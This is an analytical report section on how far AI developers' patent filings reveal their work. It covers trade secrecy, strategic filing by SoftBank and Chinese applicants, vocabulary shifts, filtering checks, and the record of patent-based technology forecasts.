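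PatentVest says that frontier AI developers don't patent their science, but it compares only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google patented the Transformer, DeepMind patented deep Q-learning, and DeepSeek's filings are almost entirely about training infrastructure.

### Choosing between a patent and a secret

A trade secret is valuable information that a company protects by keeping it confidential. It has no filing fee and can last indefinitely, but it doesn't protect against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. A patent does, but the company must let the invention be published. Four considerations affect which one AI developers choose.

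A company can enforce a patent only if it can tell that someone is infringing it. It can easily check whether a rival's chatbot lets users highlight a sentence and rewrite it, but not how the rival chose its training data or set its rewards. PatentVest sums up OpenAI's approach as patenting what competitors can observe and keeping the rest secret. That fits most of the list, except the specialised training methods.

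Patenting a training method would help competitors by disclosing it, including competitors in countries where the developer has no patent. But a patent can leave out much of the detail. IPKat points out that an applicant doesn't have to include the model's code, and that OpenAI's patents describe designs and training only broadly. A patent also reveals less if the company has already published the method.

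A training method can become obsolete before its patent is granted. Suppose a method gives its developer an advantage for 18 months. If the patent is granted after 24 months, the advantage will be gone before the developer can enforce it. A grant after 11 months leaves the developer seven months to enforce the patent, but rivals can read the method during that time.

**Abstract ideas.** US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, and in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) the Supreme Court held that carrying one out on an ordinary computer isn't enough to make it patentable. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court applied this rule to machine learning and rejected patents that only applied established methods to a new kind of data. Applicants write their patents with this limit in mind. According to PatentVest, OpenAI describes the arrangement in its patent on models trained on code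 as "non-conventional and non-generic".

Training methods may be getting easier to patent. In September 2025 a patent office appeals panel threw out an abstract-idea rejection of a DeepMind application on training one model on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. The panel treated the method as an improvement to how the model itself works. If the decision encourages developers to file more applications on training methods, most of those applications won't be public until the spring of 2027 or later.

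### What companies told researchers about secrecy

Companies in other industries also rely heavily on secrecy, especially for their production methods. In two large US surveys, research managers reported how well different kinds of protection worked.

For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 managers in 130 lines of business to rate each kind of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh used a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in manufacturing. Each laboratory reported the share of its innovations for which each kind of protection had been effective.

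| Protection | Processes, 1987 study (1–7) | Products, 1987 study (1–7) | Processes, 2000 study | Products, 2000 study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patents (to prevent copying, in the 1987 study) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 23% | 35% |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 5.1 | 5.4 | 38% | 53% |

In both studies, managers rated secrecy above patents for protecting processes, and rated patents as more useful for products than for processes. OpenAI's choices look fairly ordinary by comparison, since a training method is a process and a chatbot feature is part of a product. By the 1994 survey, managers also rated secrecy above patents for products.

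The comparison is limited because the surveys measured managers' opinions, mostly in manufacturing, decades before anyone sold a language model. Managers also rated being first above patents in every column, which suggests that a fast-moving company could reasonably decide not to patent at all.

### Fewer research papers

Research papers used to disclose much of what patents left out. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that Google would hold back AI papers until it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategic.

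A six-month embargo on a paper doesn't make patents much more useful to monitors, because the paper can still come out a year before the patent application is published. Monitors lose more when a developer never publishes the work. A company that withholds a paper to protect a method has the same reason not to patent it, so monitors tend to get neither record.

Developers do have one incentive to patent more. Publishing a method stops anyone else from patenting it later, so a developer that stops publishing loses this protection and may file a few more patents to make up for it.

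DeepSeek, by contrast, has published far more about its models than about its corporate plans. Lu and colleagues could report, without needing a patent search, that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that it uses 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, and that training cost about $5.5 million. When a developer publishes this much, a missing patent may only mean that the information is in a paper.

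### Interpreting an absence

How much a monitor can learn from not finding a patent depends on how likely the developer was to file one that would be visible by now. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is using a certain training method. If a developer using it would have a visible patent only 5% of the time, finding none lowers the estimate to about 49%. Now suppose the question is about a chatbot feature, and a developer working on it would have a visible filing 60% of the time. Finding none lowers the estimate to about 29%. (These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the search would find any patent that exists.)

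Work that began in the past year has almost no chance of appearing in a visible filing, so an empty search is uninformative even for products. If PatentVest's dates are right, a monitor relying on OpenAI's own patent applications would have missed GPT-3, Codex and the first DALL·E, because OpenAI had filed none when it released them. In 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out, IFI CLAIMS still found fewer than five OpenAI patents.

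## How does strategic filing distort patent counts?

Companies sometimes file patents for bargaining, defence, prestige or subsidies without building the invention. This strategic filing inflates their totals and can mislead a monitor as badly as missing patents can. The world's largest holder of generative AI patents probably reached that position through a series of staff contests.

### SoftBank's idea contests

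WIPO credits SoftBank with 2,985 generative AI patent families, compared with 1,083 for Google's parent, Alphabet. It links SoftBank's total to the company's strategic shift towards AI and its spending on data centres. SoftBank isn't a leading model developer, though it has a subsidiary working on a Japanese language model.

In May and June 2023, SoftBank asked employees across the group for ideas on using generative AI and received about 52,000 within ten days, according to *CEO Message* (Son, 2023), a letter to investors from the group's founder. By June 2024, it had held six contests, received more than 160,000 entries and filed more than 10,000 patent applications, according to *第38回定時株主総会* (2024), the transcript of a shareholder meeting at the group's telecoms company. Each contest had a top prize of ¥10 million. Son told shareholders that 10,000 applications in half a year was probably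 the most in the world, and compared it with about 6,000 a year at Toyota across all fields.

These contests very probably produced most of the 2,985 families. They began in 2023, when SoftBank filed virtually all of those families, and generated more than enough applications to account for them. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because neither WIPO nor the transcript links individual patents to contest entries.

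The Japan Patent Office's survey of business-method patents, which cover ways of doing business with computers, also fits this explanation. *令和７年度簡易型技術動向調査「ビジネス関連発明」調査報告書* counts 1,141 SoftBank applications mainly on such methods from 2015 to 2019, and 9,317 from 2020 to 2023. It classes only 2,434 of the later ones as AI-related, although Son said all the contest applications concerned generative AI. WIPO's search may also have missed many of these applications, in which case SoftBank's lead could have been much larger.

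SoftBank's filings account for most of the growth in Japan's generative AI patent families, which rose nearly tenfold, from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. Without SoftBank, the 2025 count would be roughly 850, about double the 2023 count. SoftBank had a smaller effect on the worldwide count. IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) calls SoftBank's contribution to the 56,000 families published in 2024 and 2025 significant, but it was only about 5% of the total.

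### Patents on ideas nobody is building

A contest entry can become a patent application without anyone building anything. Under SoftBank's rules for a 2025 student contest, entrants hand over their patent rights and the group decides whether to file. Its staff can add examples to the application, and the students don't get to review the text. The group later decides whether to ask the patent office to examine the application. The rules for the staff contests may have been different.

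SoftBank does develop some of the ideas. Its president told shareholders that the best ones went to a department reporting directly to him, with a budget to turn them into businesses. One was a personal AI assistant that the company planned to launch around September 2024. A monitor counting applications would give that project the same weight as each of the thousands of ideas that SoftBank never funded.

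In July 2023, Son wrote that he had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months, mostly on advanced AI, and that most would turn out to be "duds". In 2016, Amazon received a US patent on a cage, mounted on a robotic vehicle, for carrying workers through parts of a warehouse where robots operate. When the patent attracted attention two years later, Amazon's head of operations called the cage a bad idea that the company had never used and had no plans to use.

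Filing booms can also follow changes in the law. In 1998 a US court ruled that business methods could be patented, and filings on them soon surged in Japan too. Applications mainly on business methods rose more than fourfold, from 2,511 in 1999 to 11,540 in 2000, according to the Japan Patent Office. Examiners eventually granted only 834 of the applications from 2000, so anyone using applications to measure invention that year would have counted thousands of filings that never led to a patent.

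The same measure jumped again in 2023, from 9,620 to 17,122. SoftBank's contests probably account for much of the rise, though the Japan Patent Office attributes it to the spread of generative AI. The office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026) shows that growth in AI filings that year was concentrated in business uses, while applications on core AI technology stayed at about 2,400.

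### Defensive patents and OpenAI's pledge

Companies also file patents to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a rival sues, the company can sue back over any of its own patents that cover the rival's products. The two often settle by licensing their patents to each other. A company preparing for this has reason to patent what its rivals are likely to sell, even if it doesn't plan to sell the same thing. It also has reason to file many patents, since a larger portfolio is more likely to include something the rival infringes.

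In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, except against anyone who threatens or sues it, helps others to do so, or engages "in activities that harm us or our users". The page is dated February 2025, but lawyers were already discussing the same wording in October 2024.

*OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), an article by the US law firm MBHB, argues that the last exception leaves little of the pledge intact. Competing with OpenAI or criticising it could count as harming it. A rival whose model gives wrong answers might be harming OpenAI's users if some of the rival's customers also use OpenAI. MBHB adds that a statement on a website doesn't bind a company as a contract does, that OpenAI can change or withdraw it at any time, and that it probably wouldn't bind anyone who bought the patents.

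The enforceability of such pledges is less settled than MBHB suggests. The UK High Court issued the first judgment on the question, in a dispute over Covid-19 vaccines between Moderna and its rivals Pfizer and BioNTech. The court was interpreting a differently worded pledge, so its ruling doesn't settle what OpenAI's exceptions mean.

For someone tracking AI developers, the content of the patents matters more than the legal dispute. OpenAI's pledge limits what it does with its patents, but it can still file on whatever it likes. Its filings closely track its products, so they can be informative even if its motive is defensive. The 60 patents Anthropic bought may be useful in a lawsuit, but they are poor evidence of what Anthropic is working on.

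### Subsidies and targets in China

China accounts for most of the world's generative AI patent families, including more than 43,000 published in 2024 and 2025. According to the Japan Patent Office, annual patent applications in core AI technology rose from 1,226 in 2014 to 101,459 in 2023 in China, and from 2,733 to 19,336 in the United States. Chinese applicants filed 91.3% of the applications made in China over the decade.

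Government incentives explain some of this growth. Starting in 1999, Chinese local governments covered applicants' fees or paid applicants for filings and grants, and many officials had patent targets to meet. An applicant could profit from a patent with no commercial use. In January 2021, the national patent office told local governments to end subsidies for applications by June and to phase out those for grants by 2025. It also began cracking down on what it calls abnormal applications, such as batches of near-identical filings.

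Subsidies can't be the whole explanation, since core AI filings were still very high in 2023, two years after the deadline for ending application subsidies. Payments for granted patents could still have encouraged some of those filings, as could a lower tax rate for high-tech enterprises, a status that requires intellectual property.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Chinese applicants filed 58.7% of business-method patent families from 2015 to 2023 but only 18.6% of international ones. About 5% of their families were international, compared with 33% for US applicants and 28% for Japanese ones. This could mean that most of the inventions weren't worth protecting abroad, or that the applicants sell mainly in China.

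Legal outcomes look better for China. The Japan Patent Office's *AI関連発明の出願動向調査（国際編）* (2025) sorts core AI patent families by whether they are pending, in force, or lapsed or withdrawn.

| Core AI families | Pending | In force | Lapsed or withdrawn | Lapsed share, excluding pending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 239,558 | 142,386 | 59,375 | 29% |
| United States | 20,891 | 20,962 | 10,686 | 34% |

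The Chinese patent families have a slightly lower lapse rate than the US ones, but more than half of them are still pending, and many of the rest are recent and have had less time to lapse. The figures don't support dismissing Chinese AI patents as worthless, but they also don't measure the quality of the inventions.

Even a high-quality Chinese filing may not concern model development. State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, holds more business-method patent families than anyone else in the world, with 36,872. Another grid operator, China Southern Power Grid, has 622 families in WIPO's generative AI count, more than Nvidia's 497. A utility that patents ways of using AI to manage a power network may well be building those systems, but it would be a mistake to count its patents as evidence of Chinese progress on frontier models.

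### New labels for old technology

Counts by topic can change because applicants start using different words. An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time, each based on the pieces before it. Large language models generally work this way, but WIPO counts the two separately. Between 2023 and 2025, patent families labelled autoregressive rose from 126 to 557, far more slowly than those on large language models. WIPO suspects that applicants came to prefer the newer term, "large language model".

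Some speech patents may also have been counted under other categories. The number of patent families involving speech, voice or music fell in 2024 and recovered to 3,538 in 2025, while companies were launching voice assistants, voice cloning and music generators. WIPO suggests this may be because many voice products now run on general models that handle several kinds of data, so their patents are counted under text or other headings. Someone who relied on the speech count might have concluded that developers were losing interest in voice.

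Word searches can also pick up unrelated inventions. The word "transformer" also refers to electrical equipment, and the Japan Patent Office warns that its count of AI patents mentioning the word probably contains noise for the years before the 2017 Transformer paper.

The most recent example is "agentic" AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Axios, IFI CLAIMS put agentic patents at 15% of AI patents worldwide, up from 7% in its previous analysis. US applications on agents grew by 40% in 2025 and by 62% over two years, which implies growth of only about 16% in the first year.

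It's hard to tell how much of this is new work. The worldwide share more than doubled while US applications rose by 40%, so either growth was much faster elsewhere or IFI CLAIMS changed what it counts as agentic. Axios doesn't give a definition. The timing is another reason for doubt, because most patents published in 2025 date from before mid-2024, when few companies were selling agents. A monitor could test for relabelling by reading a sample of patents from each year and applying one definition of an agent, such as a model that chooses and carries out several actions using other software. If many older patents for "virtual assistants" or "workflow automation" meet that definition, part of the increase comes from a change in vocabulary.

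### What the usual corrections fix

Analysts can filter out weak or irrelevant patents in several ways. Most require waiting for someone to spend money or make a decision, which adds to the 18-month wait for publication. The table shows the time from first filing to each check, assuming ordinary publication.

| Check | Usable after | Main benefit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical class | 18 months | separates core AI from business uses | misses AI work filed under other classes |
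| Reading the claims | 18 months | shows what the applicant wants to own | slow for large portfolios |
| Filing in several countries | 18 to 30 months or more | removes many cheap domestic filings | removes genuine domestic ones too |
| Grant | about 25 months in the US | removes inventions that fail the legal tests | doesn't show that anyone is building the invention |
| Citations | about 3 years for the first ones | shows influence on later applicants | takes years to accumulate |
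| Renewal | about 5½ years in the US | shows that the owner still values the patent | rich companies can renew everything |

Counting only patent families filed in several countries greatly reduces SoftBank's total. SoftBank ranks third in the world for business-method families, with 11,400, but isn't among the top ten for international ones. Tenth place has 1,539, so at most 13% of SoftBank's business-method families can be international. By the same calculation, the figure for State Grid is at most 4%. For Alibaba, a Chinese company that develops frontier models, it is 35%.

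According to WIPO, only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. Some of the others are too recent to have done so, since applicants using the international patent treaty can wait 30 months from the priority date before entering most national systems. Counting only families that appear in two or more jurisdictions would also exclude any DeepSeek patents filed only in China, including its work on training clusters. The count also depends on how "international" is defined. The Japan Patent Office treats any application to the European Patent Office as international, which is why 98% of European business-method families qualify.

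China's reforms may make this check less reliable. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 set a target for "high-value" patents, and a patent can qualify by having a foreign counterpart or by staying in force for more than ten years. Once officials reward foreign filings and renewals, applicants have a reason to pay for them even if the invention is worth little.

In 2023, patent offices took an average of 14.0 months to reach a final decision in Japan, 16.0 in China, 20.1 in South Korea, 24.8 in the United States and 24.9 in Europe, according to *特許庁の最近の取組について* (安田, 2025), a presentation by a senior Japanese patent official. Japan's average is measured from when the applicant requests examination, which can be up to three years after filing, so a decision there can come more than four years after filing.

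A high grant rate can also mislead, because it leaves out applications that were never sent for examination. Among Japanese business-method applications from 2023 that had reached an outcome by August 2025, 86% had been successful. A company could file 1,000 applications, request examination of the best 50, win 43 and have the same 86% rate. For SoftBank, the number of examination requests would be more informative than the grant rate. By the end of 2026, it must have requested examination of each application it filed in Japan in 2023 or let it lapse.

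Citations and renewals are better suited to studying past technologies than to monitoring current ones, because both come late. Other companies can usually cite an application only after it becomes public, and their own applications then take another 18 months to appear. The first US renewal fee is due three and a half years after the grant. For the image-generation patent OpenAI received in March 2024, that is September 2027, more than five years after it announced DALL·E 2. The fee is also so small for OpenAI that paying it would reveal little.

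Filtering patents by technical class or reading their claims adds no delay. Filtering by class would remove most of SoftBank's contest filings from a count of core AI, but it might also remove DeepSeek's patents on storage and job scheduling, which could fall under general computing. Reading the claims avoids this problem. A random sample of 100 from SoftBank's 2,985 families would be enough to estimate the share that concern building models, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. OpenAI has only a few dozen families, so a monitor can read them all.

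## How accurate have patent-based technology forecasts been?

Patent data has given moderately good estimates of how fast whole technologies improve, but weaker predictions of which individual patents will become influential. Nobody appears to have tested whether patent data can predict what a particular company will build next, which is the forecast that people tracking AI developers would most want.

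### What economists learned from patent counts

Economists have long used patents to estimate the amount of new knowledge that research produces, which they can't observe directly. One way to check this measure is to compare patents with spending on research and development (R&D). Griliches (1990) reviewed these comparisons in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* and found that differences in R&D spending explained about 90% of the variation in patent numbers between companies, but only about 30% of the variation within a company from year to year.

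Monitors often care about year-to-year changes, such as whether a developer is stepping up its work on robots. Griliches attributes the weak link between changes in R&D spending and changes in patenting to companies' tendency to patent early in a project, while most of the money goes on development, so spending can rise a lot while patenting barely changes. The estimates he reviews imply that a company that doubles its R&D spending files only about 23% to 52% more patents, though he warns that problems with the data could make the response look weaker than it is.

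The strong link between companies may not hold for AI developers either. The evidence for it comes largely from US manufacturers in the 1970s, and Samsung's roughly hundredfold lead over Anthropic in AI patent filings is a clear exception.

In *Is There a Lag?*, Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1984) tested whether patents gave advance notice of R&D at 642 US manufacturers. They predicted each company's R&D from its R&D in the two previous years, then checked whether adding patents improved the prediction. Patent applications from the same year improved it but earlier ones didn't, so patents and R&D seem to rise and fall together. An outsider today would see even the same-year applications late, because of the 18-month wait for publication.

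The test could have missed a weak early signal, since patent counts are noisy. In 1976, more than a fifth of the companies applied for no patents and more than half applied for fewer than five. Anthropic's counts are barely higher, and at that level two or three extra filings look like a surge.

Patents also vary widely in value. Griliches cites a 1957 survey of patent owners in which patents that were in use and had made money brought in an average of $577,000 but a median of about $25,000. A few patents produced most of the gains, and a company's patent count doesn't show whether it owns one of them.

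Sorting patents into industries also causes errors. US statistics once showed Japanese companies rapidly increasing their aircraft patents when Japan's aircraft industry was still rudimentary. The statisticians had counted engine patents under both cars and aircraft, and almost all the Japanese ones were for car engines. A monitor who counts every patent mentioning a neural network as AI research could make the same mistake.

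Griliches described patent statistics as "a mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity" in a desert of data. Three decades later, Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho found in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (2021) that researchers were still concerned with the limits of these statistics.

### Estimating how fast a technology improves

A group at MIT has used citations between patents to estimate how fast each technology's performance improves, which a simple count of patents can't show. Performance means something measurable, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram or the computing a chip does per dollar.

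In an early version, which MIT News described in 2015, the group studied 28 technologies. It estimated how fast each was improving from how often later patents cited the technology's patents and how recent those patents were. The results were close to the rates the group had calculated from historical performance records, which take much more labour to assemble. But later citations take years to accumulate. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) found that the patents a technology's own patents cite are a more reliable predictor. Those citations are already listed when a patent is granted.

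Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, applied the method to almost the entire US patent system. It works as follows:

1. Define each technology, or domain, as a set of patents that achieve the same function using the same scientific principles. The group finds these sets by looking for overlaps between the US and international classification systems.
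2. Build a network in which each patent is a point and each citation is a link from a newer patent to an older one.
3. Score the cited patents for centrality. A patent is central if many chains of citations run through it, connecting older inventions to newer ones.
4. Normalise the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a patent doesn't score highly just because it is old or belongs to a field that cites heavily.
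5. Average the scores across the domain to get a single number, X.
6. Convert X into a yearly rate of improvement, K.

The idea is that a technology improves faster if it builds on inventions that a lot of other work also runs through. The group fitted the last step to 30 technologies with known rates of improvement:

K = exp(6.217X − 4.974) × a correction term

The table leaves out the correction. K compounds continuously, so a K of 100% multiplies performance by 2.7 in a year rather than doubling it.

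| Average centrality (X) | Yearly rate (K) | Performance after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2% | 1.02 times |
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 100% | 2.7 times |
| 0.9 | 186% | 6.4 times |
| 0.95 | 254% | 13 times |

The equation is very sensitive when X is high. Raising X from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the predicted growth in performance over a year, from about 6 times to about 13 times. Small errors in measuring centrality therefore matter most for the fastest-improving technologies, which are the ones that interest people monitoring AI.

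Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between estimated and observed rates, and Triulzi and colleagues report that centrality explains 64% of the variation. Since 0.8 squared is 0.64, the two figures appear to be one result expressed in two ways rather than separate evidence.

This is a good result for such a simple method. Triulzi and colleagues chose among possible predictors by repeatedly fitting each one to a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, which makes it less likely that a predictor was chosen by luck. But 30 technologies is a small sample, and the group could use only those with long performance records. These may behave differently from technologies whose performance is hard to measure, as AI's often is.

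Singh and colleagues divided the patent system into 1,757 domains and estimated how fast performance improves in each. The estimates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for managing networks of client and server computers. The 30 technologies used to fit the equation would make up less than 2% of the domains, so nobody has checked the great majority of these rates against measured performance. In 2021, MIT News quoted a member of the group calling the rates "predictions".

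### What the method can say about AI

None of the domains in the study's tables has AI in its name, so there is no published AI rate to check. The fastest domains are mostly software, which is consistent with rapid progress in AI, but the rate for managing computer networks, for example, doesn't measure progress in language models.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. The patents run only to mid-2015, and most of the inventions in them were a few years old by then. The data include neither DeepMind's deep Q-learning patent nor any of Google's Transformer patents. Adding newer patents would not be enough to update the study, because its method defines domains using a classification system that the US patent office replaced for most new patents in 2015.

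More recent measurements of AI allow a rough comparison. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much computing power each year to get the same result. On the MIT scale, that is a K of about 179%, which would correspond to an X of about 0.89. This is near the top of the range but below the fastest domain, where a K of 228.8% means almost tenfold growth each year.

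The equation can therefore produce a rate as high as the one measured for AI. This doesn't show it predicted AI's progress, because Singh and colleagues published no rate for AI before Ho and colleagues measured one. The two groups' rates also measure different things, since Ho and colleagues isolate the contribution of better algorithms, while the MIT rates describe a technology's overall performance, however its makers achieve it.

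The MIT method also gives each technology one steady rate of improvement, so it can't predict a sudden jump. Even a correct rate for the whole field wouldn't show when a model will first be able to find serious software flaws or which developer will build it.

### Predicting a new field from citations

Citations might also reveal a new field before anyone has named it. Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation* with a backtest, which makes a forecast using only data from before a past date and compares it with what happened. They checked whether patents later placed in class 442, a fabrics category that the US patent office created in 1997, already stood out in 1991.

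For each patent, they recorded which of 36 broad technology areas its later citations came from. A citation counted for less if the citing patent had a long list of references. They ignored citations from the patent's own area because they believed new fields arise when technologies combine. They then grouped patents with similar citation profiles, on the theory that such patents play similar roles.

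The method produced seven clusters from the 1991 data for agriculture, food and textiles. One of them closely matched the patents that the patent office later moved into class 442, with a correlation of 0.91. An analyst in 1991 could therefore have drawn roughly the same boundary as the office did six years later.

Érdi and colleagues chose this area partly because they knew it contained a new class, so the result is less impressive as a forecast than it sounds. A forecaster in 1991 would have had to search all 36 areas and decide how many clusters to make, and they acknowledge that the right number can't be known in advance. They don't report how many other clusters looked equally promising but never became classes, so the error rate is unknown.

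It's also doubtful that the method detected an emerging technology. By 1991, the office had already granted 2,815 of the patents it later put in class 442. If a new field had been forming, the correlation should have risen over time, but it was 0.91 in 1991, 0.90 in 1994, 0.85 at the start of 1997 and 0.92 at the end of 1999. This suggests that fabrics were already a distinct group and that the office was slow to give them their own class.

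Two features of the method would limit its use for AI. First, it needs citations from other areas, and only 7,671 of the 18,833 patents in the 1991 test had any. Computer hardware and software together make up one of the 36 areas, so the method would exclude an AI patent cited only by other software patents. Second, the citations arrive slowly. According to Érdi and colleagues, a patent is most likely to be cited about 15 months after it is granted, and that delay adds to the time from filing to grant.

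### Picking out influential patents

Other forecasters have trained machine-learning models to predict how often later patents will cite a new one. The models need only information available when the patent is granted, so they could reduce the wait for citations.

Seol, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic technology impact analysis*, did this for 10,851 US battery patents. Their model used 44 features, including the number of claims, the number of inventors and how many scientific papers the patent cites. They trained it on patents granted from 2006 to 2011 and tested it on 2,397 granted in 2012. This is a fairer test than a random split because the model had to predict later patents from earlier ones.

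The model sorted patents into "moderate", "valuable" and "breakthrough". To count as a breakthrough, a patent needed at least 4 citations within three years, 9 within five years or 24 within ten. About 4% of patents qualified. The table shows the test results implied by the published scores, along with the accuracy of calling every patent moderate.

| Period | Actual breakthroughs | Found by the model | False alarms | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing "moderate" |
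| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 93 | 20 | 19 | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| 5 years | 69 | 18 | 25 | 85.5% | 86.6% |
| 10 years | 73 | 11 | 27 | 82.6% | 83.7% |

The model is 90% accurate at three years, but always guessing "moderate" would classify only one fewer patent correctly. Over the longer periods, the model does slightly worse than always guessing "moderate".

Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because always guessing "moderate" would never find a breakthrough. About half of the patents that the model flagged at three years were breakthroughs, compared with 4% of all test patents. An analyst with time to read only 39 patents would find far more breakthroughs in the model's list than in a random sample. But the model missed almost four out of five breakthroughs, so a patent's absence from the list is weak evidence that it isn't one.

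Tsesmelis, Dolamic and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies and Leading Companies using Network Dynamics of Patent Clusters*, avoided the problem of rare breakthroughs by counting a patent as high-value if its citations over five years put it in roughly the top quarter. They trained their model on equal numbers of high-value and low-value patents. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

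In practice, other patents outnumber high-value ones by about three to one. If the model is equally good at recognising both kinds, only about 40% of the patents it flags as high-value will actually be high-value, compared with 25% if an analyst picked patents at random.

Tsesmelis and colleagues then used the model to rank technologies and companies in cybersecurity. Neural networks were among the fastest-rising technologies in data that ran to 2021, but their rise was already well known by then, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. IBM and Microsoft topped one of the company rankings, and Tsesmelis and colleagues found the results in line with what experts expected, though such agreement doesn't show that a ranking can predict anything. AS America, the company behind American Standard toilets and taps, came ninth in the same ranking, which suggests an error in matching companies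 to patents.

### Learning from Gartner's lists

Citations measure a patent's influence on later patents, which isn't quite the same as importance. Some researchers have instead taken their labels from Gartner, a consulting firm that publishes a yearly "hype cycle" chart of technologies it considers emerging. The model learns what patents looked like for technologies that appeared on the chart, then looks for other technologies with similar patents.

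Zhou and colleagues' model, described in *Forecasting emerging technologies using data augmentation and deep learning* (2020), used patents up to 2016 and correctly identified four of six emerging technologies on Gartner's 2017 chart. They had too few labelled examples to train the model well, so they used a second neural network to generate artificial ones.

Six cases are too few to establish much. If four out of six are right, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Artificial examples help with training but don't add real cases to the test.

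The labels are also questionable. Tsesmelis and colleagues note that Gartner and similar firms say very little about how they compile their lists. A model trained on the chart learns to predict what will excite Gartner's analysts, who may be reacting to the same publicity as everyone else. A technology that a developer kept secret wouldn't be on the chart, so the model would have no examples of the kind of project monitors most need to find.

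Ghaemmaghami and colleagues found no consensus on what makes a technology "emerging". Most definitions include novelty and fast growth, and some add impact, coherence or uncertainty. Tsesmelis and colleagues count a technology as emerging if interest in it is growing quickly, even if the technology is old. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about which technologies in the same patents are emerging, and both be right by their own definitions.

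### Checking forecasts against the outcome

US intelligence agencies have tried to automate this kind of forecasting. In the early 2010s their research agency, IARPA, launched a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), which funded teams to build software that would detect emerging technologies in scientific papers and patents. The programme has since ended, and IARPA doesn't appear to have published a record of which of FUSE's forecasts came true, so it provides no public evidence that the approach worked. Dewey Murdick, who managed the programme, later led the Georgetown centre behind PARAT.

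Independent audits of technology forecasts exist, but they cover many kinds of forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored past forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. This is mildly encouraging for patent-based methods, which are quantitative, but it doesn't show that patents provide good data for forecasting.

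A more complex model can also forecast less accurately than a simple one. Many forecasters assume that a technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curves with a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own recent past. Both were used to forecast the number of research papers in different fields, not patents. The two methods were about equally accurate for most technologies, but the S-curve's errors were about a hundred times larger for a minority of emerging ones.

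S-curves fail for early-stage technologies because there is little data, and many different curves fit the same few points. By the time there is enough data to choose between them, most of the growth has already happened. A neural network did better than both methods, with a modest but worthwhile 13.5% reduction in average error compared with the next best.

Glavackij and colleagues used papers because earlier research had found that trends appear in them four to five years earlier than in patents. Anyone proposing a patent-based forecast of AI should therefore show that it beats one based on papers, even though frontier developers now publish less.

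It is hard to say which patent-based method is best. Jiang and Goetz (2024), in *Natural Language Processing in Patents*, found that researchers lacked shared datasets and measures for comparing methods, and that most work used only abstracts and claims. Descriptions were left out, and at more than 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, they were too long for many earlier language models. Current models can process them whole, which should make it easier to tell a training method from a chatbot feature. They still can't recover what the applicant left out, and any improvement needs testing on forecasts whose outcomes aren't in the model's training data. A language model trained in 2026 could pick out the important patents of 2017 from memory, because its training data would show which inventions became famous.

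### From a field to a single company

The MIT method predicts how fast a field improves, and citation clusters show how a field divides into smaller ones. The battery and cybersecurity models predict how much influence a patent will have on later patents. To predict one developer's next capability from any of these, a monitor would also need to know which methods the developer is using and how well they work, and a patent doesn't have to reveal either.

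A single developer also has far fewer patents than a whole technology domain. The MIT method averages over domains, which smooths out the oddities of individual patents, but OpenAI has only 26 granted US patents of its own, by PatentVest's count. If breakthroughs were as common among them as in the battery study, about one of the 26 would be a breakthrough, and the model would probably miss it.

Even a correct prediction about that patent might reveal little about OpenAI. Other companies could cite the patent heavily because they are building similar products, whether or not OpenAI still uses the invention. The patent might also describe work that OpenAI had already published, as several of its patents do.

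A proper test at the company level would pick a past date, use only the patents that were public by then, and predict which specific capabilities each developer would release over the following year. It would then compare those predictions with forecasts by someone who had read only the developers' papers and announcements. If the patents didn't improve on those forecasts, they would have no predictive value for a monitor, even if they described the field well.

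## What do AI developers' job postings and staff moves show?

Careers pages are more useful than patents for studying a single company, because they describe work the company wants done now. In 2026 they revealed a good deal about developers' sales plans, new products and suppliers, but almost nothing about how capable the next models would be.

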